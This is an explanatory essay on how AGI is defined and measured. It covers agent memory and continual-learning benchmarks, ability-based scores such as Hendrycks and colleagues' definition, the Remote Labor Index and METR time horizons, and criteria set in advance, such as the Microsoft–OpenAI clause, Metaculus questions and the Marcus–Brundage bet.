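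The simplest thing to store is the complete record, which the model rereads as part of its context. If a job involves reading and writing 30,000 tokens a day, a context of a million tokens would hold about 33 working days, and a 250-day year would need 7.5 million tokens. Video would fill the context much faster. When the context is full, the harness can replace the older part with a summary, or the agent can write notes in files and open them when it needs them.

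Summaries and notes save space by omitting details, some of which turn out to be important. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid a hard-won improvement to his code after summarising the session, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement.

Suppose an agent forecasts electricity demand from hourly readings. It tries twelve methods and finds that the best starting point is the reading from 24 rows earlier, which is the same hour on the previous day. It writes, "Start from the value 24 rows back. This cut the error by 30%." Its next project is a different grid, with readings every 15 minutes. There, 24 rows cover only six hours, so if the agent followed its note, it would base its forecast for noon on demand at six in the morning. If the agent had written "start from the same time on the previous day, because demand follows a daily cycle",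 it could have worked out that it needed to go back 96 rows.

The better note still leaves out most of what happened. An agent writing a note has to guess what will matter in a project it hasn't seen. One of the eleven rejected methods may have failed only because of a bug and could be the best choice for the new grid. Perhaps the errors in the first project were largest on public holidays, but the agent didn't think that was worth writing down. A person who had done the work might remember the pattern on seeing a strange result in December, but the agent would have to discover it again.

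*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested notes of this kind on a series of energy-forecasting problems. After each problem, the agent wrote "insight cards" that recorded a claim, the evidence for it, how confident the agent was, where the claim applied and when it might fail. A fresh session then received these cards, cards from an unrelated series, or no cards. In one case the cards helped an agent adapt a seasonal method to a new sampling rate, as the example above requires. In another, very specific cards led the agent to keep using a weaker type of forecasting model.

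Three of the four agents produced better first solutions with relevant cards than with unrelated ones, by an average of 2.6 to 5.9 points on a 100-point scale, but then made slower progress overall. The fourth produced a worse first solution with relevant cards but then made faster progress. Relevant cards made little difference to the final results of three agents and made the fourth's worse.

### Comparing agents with and without experience

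A high score on a series of tasks doesn't show that an agent learned anything, because it might have done equally well on each task without having seen the others. The best experiments therefore run the same agent twice, once with its memory and once without.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does this in six areas, including software, disease outbreaks and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false.

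The benchmark measures learning by how much of the possible improvement the agent's memory provides:

gain = (average score with memory − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, where the maximum is 1, has a gain of 25%. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it had to rely on a notepad. A more elaborate system that kept a playbook of lessons cost the most, but GPT-5.4 gained only 8.6% with it, compared with 20.1% from its plain history. Agents often held on to mistaken early beliefs even after feedback contradicted them. The gains don't show how far the agents were from people, because the formula compares agents with the maximum score and not with an experienced employee.

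Qin and colleagues' main experiment used newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Five agents worked through series of three to five related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. One version of each agent kept its conversation and files from earlier problems, and the other started each problem from scratch. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the versions with memory led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, their lead was 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 produced clearly better final solutions with memory, scoring 7.6 points higher. For the other four agents, the two versions finished less than a point apart.

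Experience mostly gave the agents a head start. Experienced agents reached a working solution sooner, and it was usually a better one, but they then improved no faster than agents without experience. An employee who knows where the files are and which tools to use has a similar advantage, which is valuable when time is short. People also get better at the job itself, but the experiment gave the agents little chance to do so, because no series lasted more than two and a half hours and the strongest agents already scored about 80 without any experience.

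*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to real employment. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments, covering 89 occupations. In one series, an engineer reviews the flaws in a chip design, diagnoses a bug, repairs the design, tests its security and writes a notice for customers. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the assignments and completed 28 of the 120 series, even though it received feedback and a second attempt after each failure.

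Those numbers don't measure learning. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment would complete 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the series. It would pass about 46% of all the assignments, because failing one also rules out the later ones in that series. Opus 5's results were almost the same. It may still have learned something, since the later assignments have longer checklists, but to find out, researchers would have to run the exam again and erase its memory between series. The exam does show that the best agents that autumn still often failed at long sequences of professional work.

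The most impressive improvement comes from robotics. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly. Astra wrote notes on a task after one demonstration and revised a list of lessons after each practice session. The researchers then froze the notes and tested Astra. Its success rate rose from 46.7% to 81.7%, with no change to its parameters. Weaker models also did better when given Astra's list.

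By late 2026, agents could carry useful lessons from one task to the next, and the lessons sometimes helped a great deal. But none of these experiments followed an agent for the months that people often need to become good at a job. Longer use may also bring new problems, because notes accumulate outdated facts and conflicting rules.

### How much data a model needs

Remembering what one has learned is different from learning it quickly. A system might never forget anything but need a thousand examples where a person needs three, or it might learn from three examples and forget what it learned by the next day. Researchers call how much a system learns from each example its sample efficiency.

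By this measure, training a language model is extremely inefficient. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 110 million by the age of 15. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has processed roughly 7.5 trillion words, nearly 70,000 times as many. Joscha Bach objects to models that need the whole internet because of this gap.

The comparison leaves out everything the child sees. If the roughly two million nerve fibres from the eyes each carry one byte per second, a 15-year-old has received about 16 times as many bytes as the model's training text contains. But most of this visual data is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason without it, so vision can't explain much of the difference.

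Evolution might also explain some of why people learn from less data than models do. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, says that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. Their ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years, so much of the necessary skill may be inborn. But people did not evolve to program, and they still learn it from far less data than models do. Sutskever concludes that people probably have a better way of learning. He also thinks that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but understands what they know more deeply, and avoids some of the mistakes that models make.

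Bach's objection is strong if the learner is the training process. It is weaker if the learner is the finished model, because slow training can produce a model that learns quickly from its context, just as evolution slowly produced fast learners. Astra learned this way when it beat most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people needed.

Slow training is a bigger handicap when little has been written about a task. The internet contains millions of pages about programming, but perhaps none about how a particular factory schedules its repairs. A new employee learns this in a few weeks by watching and asking questions. Ordinary training would need far more examples than the factory has, so the model has to learn from its context, which again raises the question of whether it can keep what it learned.

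### Learning on the job as the goal

Sutskever thinks the term AGI has misled people into imagining a finished mind that already knows how to do everything. By that standard, he says, "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He would rather build something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an excellent student who doesn't know very much yet but can become a programmer or a doctor. Sutskever agreed when Patel summed this up as a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how to do them all.

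Patel's standard is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn this well in any white-collar job by 2032. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds that AI companies were paying to train models in specific skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. Patel argued that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, and that AGI was not imminent if they were not. The first claim is too strong, because prior training can still be useful to a model that learns on the job, just as hospitals prefer to hire doctors who have been to medical school even though they also want them to learn at work.

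Others reply that large contexts and external memory will be enough in practice. Khoja and Hiscott quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that "models learn within the context" and that companies could train them to do it better. *When Memories Get Good* argues that context and memory can replace changes to the parameters for most practical purposes. The newsletter Interconnects attributes much of Patel's difficulty to the models not having his recent messages, documents and drafts. It expected memory features and connections to other software to change that quickly. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* adds that models could transform the economy even without continual learning, because people would reorganise work around what the models can do.

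Patel answered the argument for notes with an analogy. Suppose a saxophone teacher sends each student away at the first mistake, then writes notes on what went wrong for the next student, who has never played either. However good the notes became, nobody would learn to play. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* similarly argues that a larger context cannot help if the idea a model needs is too far from anything its fixed parameters allow it to consider.

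Astra's robot is a partial counterexample to the saxophone story, because written lessons greatly improved a physical performance. But Astra could do almost half the tasks before it had any notes. Written advice is much more useful to an experienced musician than to a beginner, and the same is probably true of models. External memory should work well for jobs that mainly require facts, preferences and new combinations of skills the model already has, as a lot of office work does. It is less likely to work for jobs that require a skill that is hard to put into words and that the model never acquired in training.

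A test for AGI should measure whether a system improves with experience as much as a person would, regardless of where it stores what it learns. People use notebooks too, and we don't consider them less intelligent for it. A direct test would be to give an agent and a new employee the same job for six months. The employee's progress would show how much improvement to expect, and comparing the agent with a copy that started each day with an empty memory would show how much of the agent's improvement came from experience.

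## Measuring breadth across abilities and paid work

Learning during a job is only one ability, so judging whether a system's abilities are as broad as a person's means testing many of them and combining the results into one verdict. Some researchers start from the abilities that psychologists measure in people, and others start from the work people do for pay. GPT-5 scored 57% under the first approach and 1.7% under the second.

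### Ten human abilities

*AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to do well in a range of information-processing tasks. Psychologists can't observe abilities directly, so they give many people many tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory organises the results of about a century of such research into three layers. The top layer is a general factor, *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others. The middle layer contains broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing, and the bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow ones.

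In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his colleagues used this theory to put numbers on their standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of the co-authors, had earlier listed 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones and builds its ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points:

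| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
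| Long-term memory storage | Recall the ending of a draft discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the same shape after a rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

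GPT-5's largest gains came from handling images and sound, a larger context and better mathematics. It lost three reasoning points on visual puzzles and a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Both models scored zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements).

The definition's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. One of them, Adam Khoja, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, as Khoja and Hiscott report.

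A late-2026 model would probably recover most of the points GPT-5 lost on reasoning, given recent results on ARC-AGI. Memory storage is harder to score. An agent that keeps notes could answer many of the example questions, such as what was on a grocery list. But Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. They count reliance on long contexts as one example, and they don't consider database search a substitute for memory that learns from experience. Two graders could therefore differ by as much as ten points on the same system, depending on whether they accept its notes as memory.

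### Rules for combining the scores

Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. Its average is 81%, which sounds close to human level. But the average would be the same for a system that scored 81% in everything, and the two systems would behave very differently. Other rules give the first system nothing at all:

| Rule | Tenth domain at 0% | Tenth domain at 10% |
|---|---|---|
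| Average | 81% | 82% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 72% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 50% |
| Minimum | 0% | 10% |

With the average, a point gained in one ability makes up for a point lost in any other. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Doubling one score then makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero. The harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, so low scores count for even more. The minimum depends only on the weakest ability.

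Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats all four as cases of one formula:

score(*p*) = (the average of *s*^*p* over the ten domains)^(1/*p*)

Here *s* is the score in a domain. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* approaches −∞, it approaches the lowest domain score. Fourati then averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

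Fourati is right that the average can hide a serious gap, but 24% is no more objective than 57%, because the range of *p* and the treatment of zeros are both choices. GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero because its memory score is zero, but Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number and reports 16%. Using 1% instead would have given about 39%. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%, but this is weak support because a single kind of puzzle can't show how broad a system is.

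Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. They warn against relying on the total and recommend publishing all ten scores, because a system that scored 90% but had no memory storage would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'". Khoja and Hiscott go further and say that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest ability.

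If that were literally true, the minimum would be the right rule, but it gives absurd results for people. Someone deaf from birth might score zero in auditory processing, and nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. They can use reading and sign language for most of what other people use hearing for. But a person who forgot every conversation overnight could hardly learn a job, however well they reasoned. How much a gap matters therefore depends on whether the system has another way to do the same tasks, and a formula that treats all ten abilities alike cannot account for that.

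### Whether human tests work on machines

A psychologist can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities tend to be correlated. People who can hold and rearrange a long list in their heads are usually good at reasoning too. The same inference may fail for a machine. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text but zero for on-the-spot reasoning, a combination that would be very strange in a person. GPT-4 could repeat a list because the list was still in its input.

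Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that psychological tests may lack "construct validity" for computers, meaning that they may not measure the ability they are supposed to. Results on Raven's Matrices, a set of visual puzzles, show that this is a real problem. Models did worse than most people when they saw the images, but when testers described the same puzzles in text, the top models gained 15 to 40 points and beat most people. For those models, the picture version largely tested how well they could interpret images. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that whoever adapts the tests still has to decide how to present them and what memory to allow, and these decisions can change the verdict even though the underlying theory comes from outside AI.

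Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial reply. Their definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so a grader who suspects that a company trained its model on the examples can reword them or find new ones. They also test many narrow abilities separately, which makes it harder for a strength in one to hide a gap in another. These measures protect against memorised answers and some shortcuts, but they don't show that a machine's score on the tested tasks predicts how it will do on untested ones, which is the main reason for giving people such tests.

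Psychology defines general intelligence as *g*, which describes how scores on different tests vary together across people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this definition. But *g* could be present in a group of machines that are all far below human level, so finding it would not show that AGI had arrived.

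### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues' grid of performance and generality avoids a single total. Its full set of levels is:

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator | People doing tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
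| 2: Competent | Median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" fits most earlier ideas of AGI, while OpenAI's charter is closer to "Virtuoso".

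The grid requires a general system to reach its level on "most" cognitive tasks but doesn't specify how many. Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, because people also fail at some things. Suppose a system is at the 90th percentile on nine tasks in ten and worse than an unskilled person on the rest. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means 90%, but not even an Emerging one if "most" means 95%. As with the formulas, someone still has to decide how many failures are acceptable.

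Morris and colleagues also want any test to cover abilities such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. To show that a system has not reached a level, a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. If the system keeps passing as testers add more tasks, its remaining failures will eventually be too unusual to matter in practice.

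According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the grid for treating generality as all or nothing, with only "narrow" and "general" columns. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* instead proposes five levels of generality, based on how many different tasks a system has mastered. These levels would help describe systems in between, such as one that can do all of a company's office work but nothing involving images.

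### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues proposed a framework to fill some of the gaps in the grid. They criticise earlier tests, including Hendrycks and colleagues', for covering too little of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with people. Their framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

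Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, although Burnell and colleagues want testers to report it too. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a tenth of general intelligence, so by their definition, running the same model on a faster computer could bring it closer to AGI.

In the evaluation, testers first give the system a wide range of secret tasks for each faculty, checked by an independent party. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with estimates of their uncertainty, but no overall score.

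Burnell and colleagues say a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties clearly lacks human generality. They write that a system above the median in all ten would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That understates what such a system could do, because few people are above the median in everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If scores were normally distributed and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, one in eleven would be. The human figure on ARC-AGI-3 is a similarly high standard.

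Nobody could yet produce a full profile when the framework came out. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and they illustrated their method with three imaginary systems. They say that cognitive tests cannot replace trying a system on the work it is supposed to do. Cognitive tests are better for explaining why a system fails, while trials on real work better predict its economic effects.

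### Judging a machine by the jobs it can do

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed paid work as the sole test of human-level AI. His "employment test" measures the fraction of the jobs people ordinarily do for pay that a machine could do acceptably. He wanted engineers to pass it by building general systems that people could teach as they teach a new employee, rather than a separate program for each job.

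The test avoids the validity problem because a machine passes it by doing the job itself, such as an accountant's. But Nilsson's fraction also needs a rule for counting. If a machine could do the 90 rarest of 100 jobs but not the 10 most common, it would pass 90% of the test counted by job title, but perhaps only a small part counted by number of workers.

Nobody has run the test on every job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest large experiment. Hendrycks is also a senior author of this study. The researchers bought completed projects from freelancers, mostly through the online marketplace Upwork, and added others with their creators' permission. The set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development, animation, audio production and data analysis. A typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200,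 although some took over 100 hours.

An agent receives the client's brief and the necessary files, and produces its own version of the work. Three people then compare it with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%, or about four. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work and missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did best at sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

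Counting the dollar value of completed work instead of the number of projects changes the results. Manus completed work worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 but earned less, $858 against $1,180.

The rate rose quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, up from a previous best of 4.17%. These three models also had better supporting software, so the models themselves may not account for the whole improvement. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 (about 99 of 240 projects) and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

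A score of 100% on the index would still not amount to passing Nilsson's test, because the index leaves out physical work, teamwork, work whose results take time to appear, and projects that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring. Agents also start each project with a complete brief, while many employees spend much of their time finding out what somebody wants.

### How long a task a model can finish

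METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's o3 it was about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The 110 minutes is how long the work takes a person, not how long o3 could work alone. A model might finish a two-hour human task in five minutes, or fail at it after a whole day.

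Half is a low standard for most jobs. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success but only 15 minutes at 80%. At the rate of progress then, a task that a model could do half the time would take about 14 more months to reach 80%. A simple curve fits both of Sonnet's figures:

chance of success = 59 / (59 + length of the task in minutes)

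Extrapolating the curve to higher reliability gives a horizon of about 6.6 minutes at 90% and 36 seconds at 99%, but even the 80% figure is uncertain. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's March 2026 figures for the same model, about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. By either estimate, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% cuts the horizon by well over half.

Equal steps on this scale also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model could move quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range without its abilities improving much.

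The measure also becomes less useful as models improve. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which uses METR's horizons to project future progress, excludes any model whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours. METR's own working definition of AGI requires a system to automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months. One month of full-time work is about 167 hours, roughly ten times the 16-hour limit. The tasks are also mostly about software, and a computer can score all of them, so the horizon is weak evidence of how well a model can tutor or manage.

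### What the two approaches say about the same models

GPT-5's scores of 57% for abilities and 1.7% for freelance work are compatible, because a project usually needs many things to go right. If a project needs ten things to go right, and each does two times in three, the whole project succeeds (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, of the time. If each went right 92% of the time, the success rate would be 43%, close to Fable 5.2's. Real projects are less tidy, but the example shows how moderate gains in ability can produce a sudden rise in completed work. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to weaknesses in the ability profile. In architecture and game design, for example, agents often couldn't check by eye whether their work was right.

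For late-2026 models, the comparison between abilities and paid work has to use individual ability tests. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 both scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with their developers' memory features, but Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as Astra in Anthropic's results. Even Fable 5.2 failed at most of the projects, so learning the rules of a small game efficiently is not enough to produce professional work.

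Fable 5.2 completes 41.3% of the projects in the index, each of which came from a specialist in that kind of work. The specialists recruited through Upwork had done over 2,300 hours of paid work there on average. No single person could match the whole group. A well-educated lawyer who had to animate a product, mix a song and draw up a floor plan would probably fail at all three. The model may therefore already do more kinds of freelance work than any individual can, and its score does not mean it is only 41.3% of the way to human breadth.

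Whether Fable 5.2 counts as AGI therefore depends on whether AGI has to match one person or a workforce. It falls short of the workforce standard because it fails at most projects, even in a sample that leaves out much paid work. It may be close to the standard of one well-educated adult, but its developer or an independent tester would have to publish its scores for all ten abilities to show that, including how much it remembers weeks later.

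## Fixing the criteria in advance and deciding who judges

Someone who has already seen a model's scores can call it AGI or not by choosing whether to compare it with a single adult or a whole workforce. Setting the standard before the results come in prevents this. But somebody still has to decide whether a system meets the standard, and companies, investors and critics may each want a particular answer.

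### The Microsoft–OpenAI contract

The commitment involving the most money was a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison points out that such a contract needs something more concrete than the definition in OpenAI's charter.

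In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had a more concrete definition, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That was about $100 billion. The definition made sense as a business term because it protected the investors' return, but it was a poor test of generality. A narrow product could earn $100 billion if enough people needed it, and a fully general system might earn little if an equally good competitor forced prices down. The companies could also have disagreed about whether a system was able to generate the profits before it had done so.

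Whatever the definition, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration it made. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. However, its rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner, so Microsoft would lose much less than before if the panel verified AGI.

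An independent panel deals with the conflict of interest, but its members would still need a definition of AGI, which the announcement did not give. The announcement did include measurable thresholds on computing power, which would apply to Microsoft's models if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself before OpenAI had declared AGI.

The panel arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Verge concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. The two companies, which knew the models better than almost anyone, had replaced a condition about AGI with dates and a payment cap.

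Just over four months later, Greg Brockman said he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. There is no evidence that the amendment prompted him to say so, but by then the claim no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has asked about AGI since 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) requires a "weak" AGI to be a single system that can do four things a typical college-educated person could do easily. Our World in Data (2023) reproduced these criteria. Barnett (2020) set harder requirements, which only some people could meet, in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The prediction market Manifold lists those requirements in a copy of the question with the same name.

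| Question | Requirement | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Pass a Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Breadth in conversation |
| Weak | Score 90% on Winograd schemas | A narrow language skill |
| Weak | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | School mathematics |
| Weak | Explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Learning |
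| Full | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it | Breadth in conversation |
| Full | Assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions | Robotics |
| Full | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject | Knowledge |
| Full | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | A narrow technical skill |

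A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The model has to work out that "it" is the trophy. A developer can train a model on millions of similar sentences, so a high score is weak evidence of how well the model learns.

Montezuma's Revenge is different because the question limits how much the system can practice the game. DeepMind's 2015 agent scored zero on it after about 38 days (roughly 900 hours) of play. The limit on SAT exams is much weaker because developers may train the system on any number of other mathematics problems.

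The harder question sets no limit on practice, so it tests learning less directly than the easier one. But a judge could still use the two-hour conversation to explain an invented card game and see whether the system learned to play it.

Both questions require a "unified" system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous*, objects that someone could train a single large model on all of the weak question's tasks. The model would have all the skills in the same parameters and could talk about its work, but it might be no better at anything else.

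There are three ways to settle the harder question. A system can demonstrate everything on the list, its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it would succeed, or a committee of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote. A company could therefore settle the question with a statement about its own model, if people found it credible. Brockman's remarks don't qualify, because he didn't mention the model car or anything else on the list.

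For the weak question, the Turing test may be the main obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the system fail. The last Loebner contest was in 2019, so someone would have to arrange an equivalent. The forecasts therefore depend partly on when someone will run the tests.

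In early 2020 forecasters expected weak AGI around 2051, judging by The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which reported a later estimate of January 2026 and said it was about 25 years sooner. More recent median forecasts were:

| Date of forecast | Weak AGI | Full AGI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
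| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Between late July and late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

In June, Metaculus' forecast for full AGI was February 2033. By December, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* gave 15 April 2030, almost three years earlier. Some of that change may have come before Astra's release on 3 September. The December forecast is also within two weeks of Metaculus' February 2025 forecast, so the recent change only reversed an earlier delay. Individual forecasters disagree widely. When the median was November 2030, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. After Astra, most forecasters still expected a system that met the full criteria to be years away.

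### Ten tasks and a bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on a test despite disagreeing about AI progress. Marcus is a well-known critic of generative AI, while Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected rapid progress. Their test, set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks, and they agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

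| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow and discuss a new film; do the same with a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; produce over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

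If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. An ordinary gambler would need to be at least 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side at those odds. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Brundage's chance of winning at only 17%.

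Eight out of ten is a demanding standard for AGI. A system that could do everything on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do would pass only six tasks, so it would still need two from the hardest group, which very few people could manage. But a system could also win the bet for Brundage while failing at two ordinary tasks, such as following a film and learning a new game, and learning the game is the only task that directly tests how quickly a system picks up a new skill.

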